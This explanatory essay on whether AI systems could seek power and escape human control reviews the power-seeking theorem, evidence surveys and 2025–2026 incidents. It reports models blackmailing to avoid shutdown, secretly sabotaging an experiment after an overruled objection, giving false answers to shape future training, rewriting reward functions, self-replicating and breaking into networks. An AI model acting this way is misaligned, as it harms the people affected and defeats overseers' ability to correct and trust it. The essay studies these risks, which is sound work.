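In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give part of the argument a mathematical basis, after critics including LeCun had said that people who feared power-seeking machines were projecting human instincts onto them. They studied agents that move between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They looked at optimal policies, the rules of behaviour that collect the most reward, and proved that in many environments most ways of assigning the rewards make it optimal to keep options open.

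A small example shows why. An agent can stop at outcome A, or it can move to a junction from which it can reach B, C or D. It stays at whichever outcome it reaches, and only the reward for that outcome matters. Suppose the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so there is no chance of a tie. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies beyond the junction with probability 3/4. Someone who knew nothing else about the agent's goal should therefore expect it to go to the junction with the same probability. If there were 99 outcomes beyond the junction, the probability would be 99%.

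The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. Stopping at A is best in the six where A gets the 4, and the junction is best in the other 18. Whenever stopping at A is best, swapping A's reward with B's makes the junction best. Turner and colleagues use swaps like this to show that at least as many arrangements favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one.

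They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2 and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

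Once an agent is switched off, nothing else can happen to it. If several other outcomes stay open while it runs, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the rules but dropping the usual score. A player caught by the ghosts is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die straight away, even though few of them resemble the real score.

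The result covers only optimal policies in environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues write that it does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also describe an environment in which the move that gives more power is the best one only a third of the time.

### Why trained goals are not random draws

The figure of 3/4 assumes that the agent is no more likely to value A than B, C or D. Developers try to make that assumption false. Suppose they train the agent to value stopping when told, so that A is worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other three rewards are still drawn uniformly at random from that scale. The probability that all three fall below 0.9 is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the junction is the better choice only about 27% of the time.

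The more options an agent has, the more likely it is to prefer one its developers don't want. With 100 outcomes beyond the junction, at least one would almost certainly be worth more than 0.9. Even if A were worth 0.99, the chance of finding something better would be about 63%. An agent on the open internet has far more options than one in a simple test, so training that is good enough for the test may be inadequate there.

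These calculations still treat the other outcomes as random, but training affects those too. Developers can penalise an agent for taking access it does not need. They can also encourage power-seeking by accident, because an agent that gives up on a long task usually scores nothing, so training favours agents that keep going and find whatever they need. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the July attack to be persistent. Knowing that trained goals are not random is therefore not enough to tell whether they make power-seeking more or less likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

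Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent AI, which he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks how much would follow. In a single decision between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is to acquire resources.

Gallow finds that when Sia faces a series of decisions or has more options, it would be somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its desires, and options that allow more choices later.

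Gallow illustrates the bias towards more choices with a game. Each day, Sia can take the prize on offer, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting, so Sia will probably wait, much as in the junction example. But he denies that this bias is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again if it survives. More plans begin with roulette, so Sia is more likely to play. Getting rid of humanity might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it.

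Gallow thinks the bias towards preserving desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. If Sia keeps its desires, it can later choose whichever of two outcomes it likes better. If its desires change, it will choose according to the new ones and get one particular outcome. If all three outcomes are equally uncertain, the better of the first two beats the third about two times in three. Gallow accepts that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

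He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't choose either. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who predicts disaster from random goals alone, but it is less useful for judging a particular trained system, whose goals are not random. Gallow says that finding out what future AI systems will desire, if anything, will take empirical work.

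### How good the evidence was by mid-2025

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded some of that work. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They judged each study on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether the study really measures the property it claims to measure.
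- Content validity is whether it covers all the important aspects of that property.
- External validity is whether its findings would hold in other settings, especially real use.

Three authors scored the studies independently, and the majority decided. If a study was inadequate on any of the three kinds of validity, they called its evidence "speculative". If it mostly deserved caution, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the findings pointed. They called the property "highly" plausible or implausible only if the study scored well on most of the three kinds. They then combined the studies into one rating for each property.

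| Property | What it means | Studies | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting towards goals without help | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
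| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get a result | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The numbers add up to more than 19 because some studies covered several properties.

Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control overall as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the concern but has serious weaknesses. They stress that this is not a probability, so it would be wrong to read it as "unlikely". They mostly assessed what systems could do, because there was little research on what systems were inclined to do. There is therefore less evidence on goals than the length of the table suggests.

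The ratings depend on how strict the graders are. The authors estimate that stricter graders would call the evidence for most of the properties speculative, while more generous ones would raise agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". The authors chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the models involved in the 2026 incidents. None of the studies scored well on external validity, and Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to get externally valid evidence for the most dangerous properties. The July attack accidentally provided some real-world evidence, which greatly strengthens the case that AI systems engage in reward hacking. The rating for situational awareness looks out of date, because Bengio and colleagues reported in February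 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

### The blackmail tests and what came after

One famous experiment in the review is Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment. Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several companies as agents in fictional scenarios, each of which gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In the best-known scenario, the model faced shutdown and could blackmail an engineer to prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder.

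These results are hard to interpret. Uuk and colleagues point out that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the model's goal, so models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive. Some justified their actions by citing the interests of the organisation they worked for. The original researchers, however, thought their artificial set-up might have led them to underestimate how often models would take harmful actions in real use.

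Anthropic at first had two main theories, that its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour or that the behaviour came from the huge body of text on which the model first trained. It now thinks the initial training text is largely responsible. Its safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and did not prepare models to act as agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

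If this is right, the blackmail tests are weaker evidence for the instrumental-goal argument than they first seemed. A model can imitate a character who fears shutdown without working out that shutdown would interfere with its own goals. Blackmail that came from imitation would be just as harmful, but developers might find it easier to train away.

Anthropic seems to have had some success in reducing this kind of misbehaviour. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well and improved behaviour on a broader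 set of tests.

This suggests that developers can influence what goals an AI system ends up with. But a score of zero on a well-known test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

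Cotra raised the possibility in 2022 that a model that understands its situation might behave well during training to win people's trust, then seize power later. Such a model would pass the same tests as one with good values.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for new failures in models from six developers. Models secretly sabotaged work, helped to cover up fraud, gave false labels and coached people to disclose confidential information. In one simulation, an AI research agent had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but its managers had decided to go ahead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 secretly interfered once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, although many of them sometimes did so openly.

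Another of their experiments comes closer to Bostrom's idea that an AI would protect its goals. The researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was no. When the researchers said that developers would use this answer to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview answered incorrectly 85.6% of the time. The rate was 27.8% when they mentioned no consequence and 16.7% when they reversed the consequence. The transcripts were the same each time, so what the model was told about future training changed its answers.

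A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's rate of wrong answers from 85.6% to 6.7%, but mostly because the model then declined to give a valid answer. Models from other developers showed a much smaller effect. That comparison is not entirely fair, because Lynch and colleagues chose cases that touched on values Claude models often defend.

Giving a false answer to influence the values of future models is a failure of oversight, even if the motive is ethical. It also suggests that a model may try to protect values whether or not rationality requires it. Still, Mythos Preview was not gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. The researchers adjusted their scenarios to find failures, so these rates do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

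### Chasing a score and seeking lasting power

People use "misaligned" both for an agent that cheats on a test and for one that seeks lasting power over people. An agent that cheats for a score needs access only until the test is scored, and its developers may be able to remove the motive by fixing the test. An agent that seeks lasting power would keep its access after the task ended and resist attempts to take that access away.

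AI systems have used forbidden means to raise their scores in the real world, most clearly in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents can also behave badly while pursuing other narrow goals. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agent acted against a person's wishes without needing any goal beyond getting its code accepted.

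The claim that an AI system would seek lasting power is an inference. Turner and colleagues' theorem supports it for optimal agents with a wide range of possible goals, but real agents are not optimal and their goals are not random. The blackmail tests put models in situations where harmful action served their goals. In July, some agents collected access for the group, but apparently only to beat the test.

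An agent that pursues a high score could still come to act against people, because it has a reason to control whatever produces the score and then to stop people from taking back that control. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. In less than 1% of cases, models rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training did not eliminate the behaviour. The conditions were artificial, and rewriting a reward function is very different from taking power over people.

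The strength of an agent's motive for power would depend partly on how far ahead its goals reach. In the junction example, suppose the junction has its own reward, drawn in the same way as the others. An agent that cares only about its next step will then go to the junction half the time instead of three-quarters of the time, because the outcomes beyond the junction no longer matter to it. An agent that only wants to pass today's test gains little from controlling a network next year. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as increasing a company's profits indefinitely, would gain much more, so developers may strengthen the motive when they give agents longer and less clearly limited tasks.

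## What a misaligned system could do through connected infrastructure

To act on a large scale through networks, an AI system seeking power would have to get into other people's machines, find computers to run on, obtain money or accounts, and withstand attempts to remove it. To injure anyone or cut off a city's electricity, it would usually have to affect physical equipment as well.

Some kinds of harm need only part of this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to find their own way in, but OpenAI supplied their computers and paid the bills without knowing what the agents were doing. A lasting botnet would need everything except the physical effect. Public evidence is strongest for access and much weaker for what comes after it.

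### Getting into other people's systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes one range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

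AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for the hardest so far.

| Range | What it simulates | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with stronger defences | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

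Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months on a cyber range called Zero Energy. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none that the designers knew of. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to complete it, and one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range to last much longer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

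AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. This limitation matters less for a rogue deployment inside an AI company, which might run with reduced safeguards, as the agents did in July.

The ranges are easier than the real world in other ways. As of July, AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. Zero Energy has better security, but it is still one simulated network. The results are good evidence that an agent could break into a reasonably well-run company, but they provide little evidence about whether a swarm could break into thousands of companies without someone raising the alarm.

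A swarm might not have to attack each organisation separately if many of them depended on the same supplier. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, knocked out some financial companies and news outlets, and disrupted hospitals and government offices, according to an Associated Press story about fears of an AI internet takeover. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of those running Windows. The failure was accidental and gave nobody control of those computers. It shows how far a failure at one supplier can spread, but not how hard it would be for an AI system to cause one on purpose.

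AI systems have shown some tendency to act through connected infrastructure. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. The agents behind the RubyGems episode had also used a shared software library.

Some people have called October 2026 "Black October" because of a run of cyberattacks involving AI. Lake (2026), in *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'*, describes incidents ranging from the use of a decade-old software flaw to AI agents deviating from their instructions. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, writes that hackers are turning into "AI agent babysitters". This suggests that people still supervise the agents, so most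 of the incidents sound like human misuse. The reports support the view that agents are now useful for breaking into computer systems, but they are not evidence of mass attacks by agents that nobody controlled.

### Somewhere to run

A rough calculation shows that a very large misaligned model would run badly on home routers and cameras, even if it took over a large number of them.

1. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte (TB) of memory.
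2. If each device can spare half a gigabyte, the model has to be split across 2,000 devices.
3. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every part of the model in order. If it takes 50 milliseconds to send the intermediate results from one device to the next, a single token takes 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 seconds.

Some of the agents' transcripts from July were millions of tokens long. At 100 seconds per token, a million tokens would take more than three years.

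The calculation understates the difficulty because it leaves out the time the devices would need to do the arithmetic and the extra memory they would need for the text they were working on. It also ignores devices going offline. If each had a 99.9% chance of staying online for the next hour, the chance that all 2,000 would stay online is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, so the system would need many spares.

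Other simplifications make the chain look less capable than it could be. If each device had 4 gigabytes to spare, the chain would need only 250 devices and take 12.5 seconds a token. Devices close to one another would also pass on their results faster. The chain could handle many texts at once, since the first device can start on a second text as soon as it has passed on the first. With all 2,000 devices busy, the chain could in theory produce 20 tokens a second. But each text would still grow by only one token every 100 seconds, which is far too slow for an agent that has to react to defenders.

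Hijacked household devices can therefore send a lot of traffic, but they cannot usefully host a model of this size. Data-centre chips can host one, because a single server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has about 1.5 TB of memory, and the connections between its chips are far faster than the internet. The largest models may be even harder to hide on home devices, since some frontier models reportedly have more than 5 trillion parameters.

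The calculation doesn't rule out a capable system ignoring home routers and misusing cloud machines instead. A rogue copy of a frontier model would probably be in a data centre, using expensive chips that belong to somebody. It might run on a stolen account, or stay hidden in its developer's own data centre, as Cotra fears. The agents that gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster in July show that this is a realistic worry. An agent could also avoid hosting a model at all by keeping its notes and instructions on a cheap computer and sending its questions to a commercial AI service.

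### Smaller models on cheap devices

Smaller models can run on more devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes how two Anthropic researchers investigated this in October using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, where it ran slowly. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory.

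The same arithmetic helps explain why. If the 15 boxes were scattered across the internet, with 50 milliseconds between them, the delays would add up to only 0.75 seconds per token, which is slow for a chatbot but fast enough for an agent that has days to work. The estimate for a trillion parameters rules out home devices as a refuge for the largest models, but not for models of this size.

How dangerous this is depends on what a small model can do, which keeps changing. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests this gap has broadly held. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude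 Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Once a model's weights are released, people can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it.

But the open-weight models near the frontier don't fit on TV boxes, so for now the models that could hide most easily are among the least capable.

### Copying itself to new machines

A misaligned system that had found somewhere to run would be harder to shut down if it also had copies elsewhere. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing copies on new computers, and keeping them running for a long time. They tested five frontier models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself, although the models succeeded at many of the steps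 involved and were improving quickly.

Researchers have since seen agents carry out more of the process in one go. In 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked agents to break into a vulnerable machine on a test network and leave a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 33% of attempts. The larger Qwen3.5-122B did so in 6% to 19%. When Palisade asked frontier models to copy Qwen's weights, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A successful copy could then repeat the process on another machine.

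The 81% result shows that a frontier model is good at installing a model on somebody else's computer. It doesn't show whether one could escape from its developer, because Opus 4.6 was copying a model whose weights anyone can download. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have had to take its own weights from Anthropic, which guards them, and then find much more powerful machines to put them on.

In a similar test, part of Anthropic's October experiments, researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and infected one with an AI worm, a program that uses an AI model to spread from machine to machine. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. When they could leave notes for later copies, their success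 rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

That last result resembles what happened on the message boards in July, where agents used written notes to make up for their short memories. It also suggests that tests of a single agent may underestimate what a long series of copies could do.

### Money and accounts

Ordinary botnets are cheap to run because the owners of the hijacked devices pay for the electricity. AI agents need far more computing power. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says this need puts attackers on "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Companies that provide commercial models can monitor users and cut them off. An attacker with an open-weight model avoids that check but still has to find the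 computing power.

At the prices from Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $11 an hour to run ($168 for 15.4 hours). A swarm of 1,000 such agents working around the clock would cost about $260,000 a day, or roughly $96 million a year. A real swarm might cost less, because it could spend much of its time idle or use cheaper models. Prices are also falling. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on the same range cost $429.

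A large criminal group could afford that, but an AI system starting with nothing would have to raise the money first. It might do paid work online, commit fraud or demand ransoms, but banks or exchanges may notice the payments. In February Bengio and colleagues reported that models were still failing the identity checks for cloud accounts. An agent can avoid those checks by using an account that somebody else has opened. In July agents did this on one service and also broke into an application that a Modal customer was paying for.

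Stolen accounts could give a misaligned system computing power at first, but they are a poor long-term source because a large, unexpected bill tends to attract attention. A hidden deployment inside an AI company would be harder to notice, because the computing power it uses might be a small part of the company's enormous total.

Lee's leash is also weaker if attackers can easily switch models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has described cases in which malicious users ran into Claude's safeguards and moved to open-source models. Those users were people, but an agent could make the same switch. It would lose some ability by moving from a frontier model to a weaker one, so commercial providers still have real influence over the most dangerous agents.

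### Holding on to a botnet

The largest recent botnets are examples of what someone can do with control over many devices. Aisuru and Kimwolf together had an estimated 1 million to 4 million compromised devices, according to Akamai, a company that delivers and protects internet traffic. Their operators used them to flood websites and networks with data at more than 30 terabits a second. They launched hundreds of thousands of attacks and sometimes demanded money from the victims. Such attacks could disrupt whole internet providers and their customers.

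The US Department of Justice and its partners disrupted both botnets in March 2026. Akamai had been working on the problem since late 2025, and it thanks 20 companies and organisations and police in the United States, Germany and Canada for their help. The botnets lasted for months and launched record-size attacks, but they never came close to controlling the internet, which connects billions of devices.

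Many security experts were unconvinced when Amodei warned in September that a swarm might soon take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that this would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet is made up of many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people could invent endless science-fiction plots if they did not have to explain how those plots could come true.

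Other experts in the same article were more worried, but about smaller harms. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, said that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage", and would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson of Ivanti pointed out that a swarm does not have to be perfect, since thousands of agents making good enough decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption. Dhamani and Madduluri could both be right, because an attacker could cause billions of dollars of damage without controlling most of the internet.

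Anthropic's October research was partly an answer to these critics, who had said that AI models were too large to move around and would not find enough computing power. Zhou and Freeman argue that small models on cheap devices could get around both problems. Such a replicator would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". It might also spread from household devices to data centres, which have better hardware. They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and think working replicators may be possible soon after.

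They also expect the spread to be slow, with the number of devices doubling every few days. If each doubling took three days, a replicator that began with 15 TV boxes would still pass 980,000 devices after 16 doublings, or 48 days. That is about the size of the lower estimate for Aisuru and Kimwolf, and the devices would have enough memory for some 65,000 slow copies of a 26-billion-parameter model. In practice, growth would slow as easily compromised devices ran out and internet providers began to react, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

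Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He called the work an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines needed no password. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and even so had not shown what the headline suggested.

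Kurtzer is right that the experiment does not show a small model spreading through real, protected devices. Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified and say that small models cannot yet do the whole job. Their claim is about the trend, so the best test of it is whether small models catch up with GLM-5.2 on schedule. But a small model that matched GLM-5.2 in a network without passwords would still be some way from being able to spread across the internet.

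His point about instructions matters because a worm that somebody released on purpose could still lead to a loss of control, and many people could release one if small models became good enough. This route depends little on whether AI systems would develop power-seeking goals.

Two academics in the Reuters story took a middle position. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways into unfamiliar devices. The Anthropic tests offer some support for his concern, since a 9-billion-parameter model got itself running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the summer's events but warned against treating it as a prediction. She said the likelihood was unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

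A botnet of small models would be a serious nuisance and perhaps a very expensive one. It would probably be less capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and even less capable than the models companies could use to defend against it. A botnet would be more alarming if a frontier model in a data centre planned its actions and sent it orders, but it would then have a central point that could be shut off. A botnet therefore can't yet be both highly capable and without an off switch.

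### Reaching physical equipment

The computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories are harder to reach than office computers because operators usually keep the two on separate networks, with few or no connections between them. An intruder who reached them would also need to understand the physical process they control. Closing a valve may be harmless at one site and dangerous at another, and the information needed to tell which may be found only in local drawings or known only to staff. Much of the equipment is decades old or built for a single site, so a model has less public material to learn from.

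Mechanical safety devices and manual control add protection. A relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the control computer reports.

Manual control can limit the damage from a cyberattack. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored the supply within hours by operating switches by hand. The attackers were skilled and had a clear aim, but they did much less damage than a bad storm does.

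Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower is the best public sign that AI agents are getting closer to this ability. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, in which AISI describes its company and industrial ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance kept rising as the models used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. Each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power, which is expensive, but a patient attacker with enough money could do it. However, the industrial range has only seven steps, and the simulation has no engineers on duty. Completing it in 3 of 10 attempts is a long way from disabling a real power station, let alone many at once.

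An attacker can also stop a physical service without reaching the control equipment. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and it stayed closed for five days. A swarm that could reach only office computers might therefore still cause shortages if companies did not trust their systems enough to keep operating.

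In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) worry about agents built to attack infrastructure. They argue that governments have good reason to develop autonomous cyber weapons aimed at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services puts pressure on an enemy. A government might also want a system that would retaliate by itself if an attack killed the country's leaders. If such an agent escaped its makers' control, it would already have the specialised knowledge that a general-purpose model lacks. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

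Dubber and Lazar think an escaped cyber weapon would be worse than an escaped drone because a drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software can copy itself and keep going. This is only partly true of AI agents because, as Lee points out, they need a steady supply of computing power. A cyber weapon that disabled the electricity grid might also disable the data centres it was running on. Dubber and Lazar want countries to invest in analogue backups so that essential services can keep running when the computers fail, which would help against almost any attacker.

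Many operators are connecting more equipment because it saves money. Engineers can watch dozens of sites from one control room instead of driving to each, and manufacturers can service their machines remotely. Sensor data can show that a pump is wearing out before it breaks. Solar panels, home batteries and car chargers often connect to the internet from the day they are installed. Each one is small, but together they can affect the grid. As fewer people work on site, fewer may remember how to run the equipment by hand.

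AI gives operators another reason to connect their equipment, since a model can't manage a process it has no access to. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, distinguish between AI systems that spread into critical systems on their own and those that people deliberately put there and later lose control of. They mention power grids and financial systems as examples. Deliberate deployment avoids most of the obstacles described in this section. An AI system that a utility used to balance its grid would already have access, computing power and an authorized account, and its operators would have given it information about how the equipment works.

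## Whether people would notice and stop it in time

The agents that attacked Hugging Face lost their access because people still controlled the computers the agents were using. An incident like that would become a lasting loss of control if people noticed too late, were unwilling to act, or no longer controlled anything the AI system needed.

### Whether the warnings come early

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice early. Their continuity hypothesis is that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while AI systems are still too weak to do serious harm and too clumsy to hide what they are doing. They think the events of summer 2026 fit this well, and point out that the public reaction was fierce even though the damage was fairly small.

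Cotra fears that the summer's events may have been the last clear warning, because later swarms could hide better and AI companies might mask the problem without solving it.

Kapoor and Narayanan think the agents left traces because they were bad at hiding them, while Cotra thinks they were hardly trying to hide from people and could easily have done better. If an agent tried hard to deceive its overseers and they still caught it quickly, that would be good evidence for the continuity hypothesis. If a company found a rogue deployment that had been running for months, especially one that had weakened the company's monitoring, that would strongly support Cotra's view.

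A year with no detected incidents would be weak evidence that agents were behaving well, since they could also be hiding their misbehavior. A company could learn more by planting harmless test agents in its own systems and counting how many its monitors found. If the monitors missed 6% of such agents, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding all 50 in a test (0.94⁵⁰). Finding all 50 would therefore suggest a miss rate below 6%, though only for agents that hide no better than the planted ones.

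The record since July is mixed. OpenAI's monitors caught an agent on the internet within minutes in September, but other cases came to light slowly. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported on 16 September that the company was starting a new process for staff to report problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an agent that bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June. The authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. A late disclosure doesn't prove that the company noticed late, but either way, outsiders who could have protected themselves find out late.

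### What OpenAI changed

After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the research model responsible for most of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It extended its monitoring, which had missed some of the training and tests in which models used tools. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was checking.

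Under the new rules, OpenAI also aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

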